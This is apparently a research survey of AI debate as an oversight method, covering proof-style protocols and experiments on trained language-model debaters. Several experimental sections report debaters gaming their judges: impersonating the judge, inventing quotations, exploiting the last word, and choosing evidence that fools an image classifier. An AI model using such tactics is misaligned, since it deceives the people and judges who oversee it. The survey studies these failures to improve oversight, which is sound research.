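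Without stability, Bob could hide his error. If the claim required 99 sub-claims to all be true, he could still give it a 10% chance while being off by less than 0.01 on each, which would leave Alice very little to win.

Now suppose Alice is lying. Her argument needs all nine of its steps to be true, but one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be false. His probability for the whole argument is then 0, as it should be, and his probability for each step is 8/9.

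If Alice calls Bob's number too low, she gains 1/9 when the step she picked is true and loses 8/9 when it is false. Each step is true eight times out of nine, so her average gain is zero whichever one she picks. Alice therefore can't profit from hiding the mistake from both herself and Bob, even though Bob never finds it.

This works only because Bob can give probabilities for combinations of steps. If he had to treat the nine steps as independent, each with a probability of 8/9, the whole argument would have a probability of about 35%, which would contradict his correct view that it is false.

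### A Bob for every Alice

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim and has a ρ-stable argument gets an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, where d is the number of levels. This holds for all but a small fraction of questions. In the other direction, for every Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below

(her share of correct answers)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

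where η can be as small as the designer likes, though a smaller η requires a larger Bob.

The proof constructs this Bob by starting with equal probabilities for all combinations. If Alice's strategy can exploit these probabilities on average, the procedure adjusts them to remove the advantage, then repeats the check. After a limited number of adjustments, she has no advantage left. Nobody could run this procedure in practice, since each adjustment uses the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him some other way.

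Bob's size grows in proportion to q · 2³ᑫ, apart from other factors, where q is the number of sub-claims. The exponential part is about 134 million with nine sub-claims and a 90-digit number with 99. An argument with many parts therefore needs several levels, each with only a few sub-claims.

The guarantee also holds only on average over some collection of questions, and the right Bob depends on Alice's strategy. Game theorists call this arrangement a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. Alice, the leader, commits to the best strategy possible given that Bob, the follower, will choose the best reply to it. If the arguments are almost always stable and Alice can answer their sub-claims, she answers nearly every question correctly in any such equilibrium.

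If the argument isn't stable, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest one still can't benefit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that only the system's usefulness depends on stability, not its safety. But a system that rejects too many correct arguments may not be much use, and it is unclear how often Alice could find a stable argument for something she knows.

### Sampling the claims that matter

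Li and colleagues propose a later protocol for the same kind of problem, in which Bob gives no probabilities at all. He only has to see how much Alice's conclusion depends on each sub-claim. At each level, they do the following:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and says whether each one is true. If her values don't lead to the answer she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her values. If the result is above a limit ρ that the designer has set, she loses.
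3. Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that one.

After d levels, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if they agree with her value for it.

The measure in the second step is called *fractional block sensitivity*. A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them and right about the rest. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of at least 0, such that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight:

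minimise t₁ + … + t_q, where the sum of tᵢ over each sensitive block is at least 1.

Another definition gives weights to the sensitive blocks instead. For each sub-claim, the weights of the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1, and the fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible total weight of all the blocks. The two definitions always give the same number, by a standard theorem about optimisation problems of this kind.

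Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. At least 17 of these 66 would have to be wrong to bring the support down to 49, short of a majority, so every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them. If each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get 0, every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. The weights of all 99 papers add up to 66/17, or about 3.9.

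We can check that no smaller total is possible by using the second definition and giving equal weight to every set of 17 papers chosen from the 66. Each paper is in 17/66 of these sets, so their total weight can reach 66/17 without any paper exceeding its limit of 1.

If Alice says 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake reverses the result. Each paper is then a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total weight is 50.

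### Why a lie gets caught

Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, whatever her strategy.

Suppose she is defending a false answer at some level and her split passes both checks. Let B be the set of sub-claims whose values she got wrong. Correcting all of them would give the true answer, which is the opposite of hers, so B is a sensitive block. The weights in B add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, so he picks one from B with probability at least 1/ρ.

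If Bob does, Alice has to defend a false answer at the next level too, and the same argument applies again. After d levels, the probability that she has defended something false at every level is at least (1/ρ)ᵈ, and in that case the human judgment goes against her. Alice can adapt each split to Bob's earlier picks, but this doesn't help her because the lower bound of 1/ρ holds for every split that passes the checks.

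The following table assumes that the splits at all three levels are of the same kind.

| Alice's values for 99 sub-claims | What her conclusion needs | ρ | Bob's chance of catching a lie in three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 true | A majority | 99/50 ≈ 2.0 | At least 1 in 8 |
| 66 true | A majority | 66/17 ≈ 3.9 | At least 1 in 59 |
| 50 true | A majority | 50 | At least 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 true | All of them | 99 | At least 1 in 970,299 |

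With 66 true sub-claims at each level, ρ³ is about 58.5, while there are 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss proves that she lied. Repeating the debate 268 times catches a lie with 99% probability and takes 268 human judgments. Alice has to answer 297 sub-claims in each debate, or fewer than 80,000 in total.

The last row covers the argument about prime factors. Every range has to be free of factors, so ρ equals the number of ranges. With a limit of 4, Alice would lose as soon as she presented more than four ranges. An honest Alice defending a number that really is prime would lose in the same way and would need a better argument. Ordinary mathematical proofs have the same difficulty, because one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring a machine-checkable proof for such claims and keeping debate for claims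 that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The 50 papers are a harder case because, if the literature is split 50 to 49, even an honest debater can't make the vote less sensitive. Rejecting the argument seems reasonable when each of the 50 judgments could easily be mistaken, but then the protocol can't settle close questions by a simple vote.

Bob's calculation can also be hard. With 99 sub-claims there are 2⁹⁹ sets to consider, and if the rule for combining them is complicated, there might be no faster method than checking every set. For a majority vote, he can just count, because all the sub-claims that Alice calls true play the same role.

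### Can another protocol do better?

Li and colleagues' lower bound from the last section means that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can use substantially fewer human judgments on the same arguments. The checker stands for both the judge and an honest Bob. It sees the whole tree of sub-claims at once and may ask m questions, each depending on the earlier answers.

The idea is to change human judgments where the checker is unlikely to look. Suppose the fractional block sensitivity is at least ρ at every split. Then for any checker, there is a set of claims at the bottom of the tree whose reversal would change the correct answer, but which the checker looks at with probability at most m/ρᵈ. If people judged exactly those claims differently, the checker would usually miss the change.

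A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases therefore needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) · ρᵈ

questions. For three levels of 99 sub-claims, each with a two-thirds majority, being right at least 90% of the time takes at least 47 questions. Li and colleagues' protocol does it with 134. The gap doesn't grow with the number of levels, as long as the required certainty stays the same.

This limit assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different, since otherwise one answer would settle them all, and that the checker can learn about a judgment only by asking for it. A debater that could predict many judgments from a general understanding of people would escape the limit, unless every prediction counted as a question. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could open the black box as fully as the proof of IP = PSPACE does, which would mean reading the code behind human judgment.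 But they think a weaker assumption might allow better protocols.

### Planning for an opponent that isn't there

Bob's rule in the protocol of Li and colleagues works against every Alice and on every question, unlike the estimator's probabilities. They call following the protocol honestly a *dominant strategy* because neither debater needs to know the other's plan.

The difference matters when a designer deletes a comment round and Bob has to assume a comment that Alice never made.

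With a dominant strategy, he can assume any comment. His rule depends only on the current split and Alice's values for it, so he would pick sub-claims with the same probabilities whatever the comment is.

If an estimator's probabilities are a reply to one particular Alice, they may be useless after a comment she never made, like those of the trained Bob in the eight-gate debate. Bob still has a good reply to her in the shortened debate, but he may have to work it out from scratch.

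The same goes for planning several moves ahead. A prover with a dominant strategy has a good answer to any reply, so it can plan without predicting which reply its opponent will choose. A prover that has only learned to answer one opponent must predict that opponent's actual replies, which requires an accurate model of it. Because the opponent keeps changing during training, a model that was accurate earlier may now be wrong.

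### Proofs without an opponent

Chen and colleagues replace Bob with random checks, so there is no opponent whose strategy matters. A single prover can't plan for these checks once it has committed to its answers. This approach requires a robust computation, whose result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human judgments are wrong. Only judgments that someone has falsified directly count towards ε, even if they change which questions come later.

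The simplest version of their protocol for robust computations uses a *hash tree*, a way to compute a short fingerprint of a long list so that one can later reveal a single entry and prove it was on the list.

1. The prover runs the whole computation, lists every question it would put to people along with the answer, and sends the fingerprint of the list.
2. It proves that it knows a list with this fingerprint that leads to the claimed result. Cryptographic methods keep this proof short, even if the list is very long.
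3. The verifier picks about 1/ε random entries. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to people.

If the claimed result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the answers on the list must be false, and a random check is likely to find one. The prover can't swap in a better list after seeing which entries the verifier picked unless it finds two lists with the same fingerprint, which is possible in principle but would take far too long. Limited computing power therefore hinders the cheating prover here, whereas it made it hard for an honest Bob to refute an obfuscated argument.

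With three levels of majority votes among 99 sub-claims, and at least two thirds agreeing in every vote, a liar has to falsify at least 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,299 answers at the bottom to change the result. Each random check then has at least a 1 in 198 chance of finding a false answer, so about 900 checks catch a lie 99% of the time. In debate, 268 checks were enough because Bob checks only sub-claims that could have helped Alice's lie. Li and colleagues point out that robustness is the special case of their condition in which every judgment has the same weight.

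The single prover also has to work out all 970,299 answers before sending the fingerprint, whereas Alice only needs the answers along the path Bob picks. The verifier needs a short, exact description of the whole computation in advance, while in Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice can decide how to split a claim when she gets to it.

Chen and colleagues give several protocols with different requirements. In the following table, d is the number of layers of questions that depend on one another, and D is the circuit's depth. The numbers leave out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the desired level of certainty.

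| What the protocol requires | Which cheating provers it stops | Human judgments | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robust computation | All | d/ε | d · D |
| A robust computation | Those limited to polynomial time | 1/ε | A constant number |
| An oracle that is a low-degree polynomial | Those limited to polynomial time | 1 | Almost constant |

The last version works for computations that aren't robust, and it needs only one query. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers, and the verifier compares the two at a random point. As in sum-check, two different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a random point, so the verifier will probably detect even a single false answer.

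Human judgment has no known structure of this kind. Chen and colleagues have in mind databases, such as a copy of the web. Any database can be turned into a low-degree polynomial that agrees with it on every entry. But the value of that polynomial at a random point generally depends on all the entries, so the single query takes little computation only if someone the verifier trusts has already computed that value.

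## Do trained language models debate as the theory assumes?

In the theory, the honest prover has a winning strategy and follows it. A trained language model does whatever raised its reward in training, and the judge that gave the reward may have weaknesses that no proof accounts for. Experiments can show that debate helps such a judge without showing that the debaters adapt to each other. Two models that ignored each other could still help, because the judge would hear the case for both answers.

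### Do debaters answer each other's points?

The first experiments with capable models did not settle whether trained models debate as the theory assumes. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges reach correct answers, while Kenton and colleagues found only a limited gain over a judge working alone. Both teams also tested *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent.

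*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with *double consultancy*, in which two models argue for opposite answers to a reading-comprehension question without seeing each other's arguments. Judges did almost as well with double consultancy as with debate, at about 77% accuracy. Either the debaters weren't really refuting each other, or the judge gained little from the refutations. Training the debaters did raise the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training the consultants did not raise it.

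More recent debaters do respond to their opponents, though not always honestly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both sides of a debate about competition-style mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether her final answer is right. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob gets the rest.

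Without Bob, Alice learned to win votes by tricks such as writing passages that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all her solutions contained them. With Bob in the game, she no longer relied on such tricks. Her best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when her reward came directly from the correct answers.

Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, which he could do only by responding to her particular solution. He also learned to quibble about the wording of the problem. In one version of his instructions, he was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but his reward did not encourage this, and late in training he rarely conceded.

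When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words, Bob began to bluff by inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. In error-pointing, invented quotations couldn't sway the verifier, because the verifier reads Alice's own value for the gate that Bob names.

The experiment also differs from error-pointing in that the judge rules only on the answer, which can be right even if the solution is flawed. Pointing out a real mistake therefore doesn't settle the debate, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

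In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob alone, using the correct answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The judge's votes may respond too little to Bob's arguments, or may be too noisy to learn from.

A critic also needs information that the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests the idea that debate helps when the critic can classify answers more accurately than the judge can alone. In one set of runs, the critic and the judge shared a base model. Varying the judge's size and instructions changed debate's score by at most 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, while consultancy's score depended on the judge. In one of the four conditions, debate still scored 0.073 higher than consultancy.

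### Do more rounds help the judge?

Kenton and colleagues also let Alice reply to Bob's criticism. With the normal judge, her reply did not help. With the weakened judge, it made the verdicts more reliable and Alice's solutions more accurate, almost matching the results with the normal judge and no reply. But Alice's replies were full of capital letters and accusations against Bob, which was not the kind of argument the researchers wanted.

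Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a partly similar result in 2026 without training any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which came to more than 50,000 messages and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the debates, and the researchers calculated which solutions Alice would pick if she knew the scores.

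The main tests used 28 questions of three kinds. On programming tasks, picking the solutions that the judge rated highest made Alice less accurate. Adding a critique reversed this, and a rebuttal raised her accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped with the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but it lowered her accuracy on proofs in the formal language Lean.

A longer debate also gives the models more room to think, so Arcadia Alignment compared it with giving Alice the same amount of extra text for private thinking. Debate still did better on the programming tasks and the puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs.

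Other studies vary the number of rounds in cooperative discussions, where models try to agree on an answer. *When Order Matters* (2026) had three models discuss 50 difficult science questions, and most of the gain in accuracy came by the fourth round. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), Llama-3 and Gemma-2 talked for one to five rounds and did best after one, with 79.7% accuracy. In longer discussions, Llama-3 sometimes got stuck in a loop. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites one earlier paper that found accuracy levels off after four rounds and another that found more rounds reduce it.

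We can learn little about oversight from these results, because no model in such a discussion gains from misleading the others. The results also don't contradict the theorem that debate can decide harder problems with more rounds. That theorem compares the best possible play for each number of rounds, and a fifth round adds nothing if the models produce nothing new in it.

### Taking turns or speaking at once

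In theory, it makes little difference whether provers take turns or speak at the same time. Bob speaks last in the bit-by-bit model, but the verifier's rule must let an honest Alice win whatever he says. A real judge, however, may favor a prover just for speaking last.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats directly in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with three turns of about 200 words each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. When the models took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings.

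The second speaker can tailor its argument to what the first has just said, and nobody can answer its final turn. The experiment doesn't separate these advantages from a judge's tendency to favour the text it read last. In the simultaneous format, Carro and colleagues could show the judge both orders and average the results, but swapping the order makes no sense when one message replies to another.

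Because the questions have no agreed answers, the experiment can't show which format makes a judge more accurate. The debates may also have had little effect on the judge, which chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time in both formats, whichever models were arguing.

Sensitivity to speaker order also depends on the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which covers claims about COVID-19 and the climate, speaker order affected GPT-4o's verdicts more than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's.

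Training can teach a model to exploit having the last word. In runs on competition mathematics from 2026, with Qwen3-30B as both debaters and Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the critic learned to call the solution correct in its first turn and incorrect in its second, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, even though the solutions kept improving.

This is adaptation in the formal sense, because the critic's messages depend on its position in the debate. It would never mislead a deterministic verifier that satisfied the definition of a valid debate. The weakness is in the judge, and simultaneous final statements might hide that weakness without removing it.

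### Does looking ahead make debaters more honest?

Small images allow a cleaner test, because a computer can work backwards through every possible debate. In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues tested debate with a judge that sees only a few pixels. A 2026 version of the game divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four of them. Alice names what the image shows, such as the digit 7. She and Bob then choose which cells to reveal. Alice tries to raise the judge's confidence in her answer, and Bob tries to lower it. In consultancy, Alice picks all four cells.

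The experiment controls how well the players look ahead by making them *quantilizers*. A quantilizer ranks its possible moves by the value of the positions they lead to, then picks one at random from the best few. If it always picks the best move, it plays perfectly, and if it picks from all its moves, it plays at random. The calculation works backwards from the judge's scores, as in the toy game at the start, but replaces each maximum or minimum with an average over the best few moves.

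The first judge had learned to recognise images from random cells and didn't change during the experiment. When Alice played alone, looking further ahead made her less honest, because she found rare combinations of cells that fooled the judge. As her choice of cells went from random to perfect, she named the right class less often on all six sets of images, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points.

Alice's accuracy hardly fell with Bob in the game. When both played perfectly, it was between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above its level with random cells. Debate did not beat random cells by more than 2.9 points at any strength, so its main effect was to stop Alice from exploiting the judge. Giving Bob more foresight than Alice made her answers slightly more accurate, but his choice of cells made it harder for the judge to recognise the image on its own.

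The judge then trained on the cells that the players chose, and it was also given Alice's claim. The players now looked ahead over a sample of 1,296 combinations per image. The table shows how often Alice named the right class on two of the image sets when Bob attacked her claim without making one of his own.

| How the cells were chosen | Handwritten digits | Clothing, altered to make it harder |
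|---|---|---|
| Alice chose all four | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Alice chose two, then Bob chose two | 93.4% | 75.4% |
| They took turns, one cell at a time | 88.9% | 65.5% |
| As in the second row, but the judge didn't know who chose which | 94.1% | 75.9% |

Once the judge had learned how the cells were chosen, debate had no real advantage over consultancy. The judge also did no worse without knowing which player had chosen which cells, so it apparently made little use of the fact that one player was trying to mislead it. More turns lowered accuracy, though the reason is unclear.

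Images may be unusually easy to judge without debate, because a few random cells often show roughly what an image contains. A judge can rarely answer a question about a book from a few random lines.

Arcadia Alignment's sampled debates let the players look ahead in a similar way, but with language. Picking the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one had no clear effect on Alice's accuracy. The experiment had too few questions to rule out a small benefit, and the questions may have been too easy for a stronger critic to matter.

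### Training the verifier as well

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, trained both the provers and the verifier, using examples with known answers. They compared several protocols:

| Protocol | Who sends messages | What it can decide in theory |
|---|---|---|
| adp | One prover sends one message | NP |
| debate | Two opposing provers argue | PSPACE |
| nip | One prover and the verifier talk back and forth | PSPACE |
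| mnip | The verifier questions two provers on the same side separately | NEXP |

They also included mac, a short protocol with two provers, in their tests on computer programs.

In a first task, small neural networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points had the same structure. With nip, the verifier learned to accept matching pairs almost perfectly. A simple method is for the verifier to pick a random point in one graph and have the prover find its counterpart in the other. The prover's answer is convincing only because it depends on the verifier's choice, as with Marla and her cups. In adp, the verifier can't ask anything, so it can't use this method. Debate and mnip didn't improve either, probably because the method is harder to learn with more than one prover.

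The second task was to decide whether a Python program matches its description. GPT-4o-mini had inserted a small bug into half of the programs, typically by changing about seven characters. The provers were GPT-4o and the verifier was GPT-4o-mini. All the protocols did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone, and nip and mnip did best, with gains of about 11%. Mnip also had the fewest programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts.

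This order partly reflects the training method. Hammond and Adam-Day trained the models on their own past conversations, keeping only those where the verifier had decided correctly. A verifier that starts out rejecting most programs then learns mainly from correct rejections and rejects even more, which hurt debate in particular. When they replaced some of the verifier's decisions with the right answer, every protocol had fewer programs that the verifier always got wrong, and debate did particularly well on this measure. They didn't test whether it matters if debaters take turns or speak at the same time.

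### Why did prover-estimator training fail?

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models for prover-estimator debate, where Alice splits a claim into parts and Bob estimates their probabilities. They conclude that the method consistently fails to elicit truthful reasoning.

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages of several thousand words. Alice and Bob started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for human judgment. Training on every batch of debates pushed Bob's probabilities towards the verdicts on the sub-claims. Alice learned by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch.

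Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60% throughout, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Runs with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3B model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Bob gave each one a probability near 50%, even though he could read the passage.

Guan and Hou argue that the protocol's incentives don't translate into something models can learn. Their results support this only for their own setup. Alice barely changed in training, as they note, so they never saw how a prover behaves once it has learned to pursue its reward. Alice received at most 20 updates in the main runs, which had up to 100 batches, and only about 24 in the 8B run, which had 120. Because Alice changed so little, it is also hard to accept their abstract's claim that the models converged on strategies that exploit the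 estimator.

Bob, the estimator, was also a problem, because no set of rules can get useful probabilities from an estimator that can't tell whether a statement about a story is true. Alice's poor sub-claims made his task harder, and the verdicts that should have corrected him were noisy. Each weakness made the others worse, so the experiment can't show which came first.

The experiment provides the least evidence about the protocol itself. Bob gave a probability for each sub-claim, whereas the 2026 version of the theory requires one for every combination of true and false sub-claims. He was trained using verdicts on sub-claims throughout the debate, although the protocol is designed so that people judge only the last one. Guan and Hou also planned to compare the method with ordinary debate, but they report only a comparison with untrained models and give no accuracy on the original questions.

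They sensibly suggest separating the causes by first training Bob on sub-claims that a program can check, and training Alice against him only once his probabilities are reliable.

Training two debaters together can work with larger models. Kenton and colleagues tested each player against versions of its opponent from slightly earlier and later in training. Both players stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training and showed no sign of cycling through the same strategies. The experiment used ordinary debate with a critic, so it doesn't show that an estimator could also learn its role.

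### When the judge reads everything

Lemma 3 deletes rounds that the verifier never reads on any input or transcript, but in most of these experiments the judge reads the whole debate. In a 2023 progress update, Anthropic described this as a deliberate choice to use one continuous transcript, with no single point for the judge to focus on. This design should make debates less brittle, but it can mean that some questions take an extreme amount of work to settle.

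A language model judge processes every word of the transcript, and any word might change its verdict. The set S of positions that the verifier might read is therefore the entire transcript, so the lemma doesn't let us delete anything. Alice's impersonations of the judge showed that even words containing no argument can matter. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that a correct verdict also doesn't limit what else a transcript conveys to its reader.

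A human judge may skip a paragraph in one debate but might have read it if something earlier had made them suspicious, and nobody can list what they would do with every possible transcript. Testing can't establish that a round never affects the verdict. Even if replacing the round leaves the verdict unchanged in a thousand debates, it might change the verdict in another, and a dishonest debater has a strong incentive to look for that case.

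The number of queries is also far from logarithmic. Reading a critique of 150 words takes about 7,200 one-bit queries, compared with 63 for error-pointing on a circuit of 10¹⁸ gates.

None of these experiments limits the judge to a logarithmic number of bits, deletes a round that the judge couldn't read, or has an honest debater simulate its own missing message and assume its opponent's. The image game comes closest because the judge sees only four of 36 cells, but the players choose the cells and the judge reads everything they reveal.

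A designer could create a true never-queried round with software that shows a message to both debaters but hides it from the judge. The models' private reasoning in Kenton and colleagues' experiment doesn't count as one, because the opponent can't see it either.

Arcadia Alignment's debates suggest what could go wrong if a deletion removed a model's only space for notes. The researchers switched off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so the critic had to look for mistakes while writing its message to the judge. It often announced several that turned out not to be mistakes before it found a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it.
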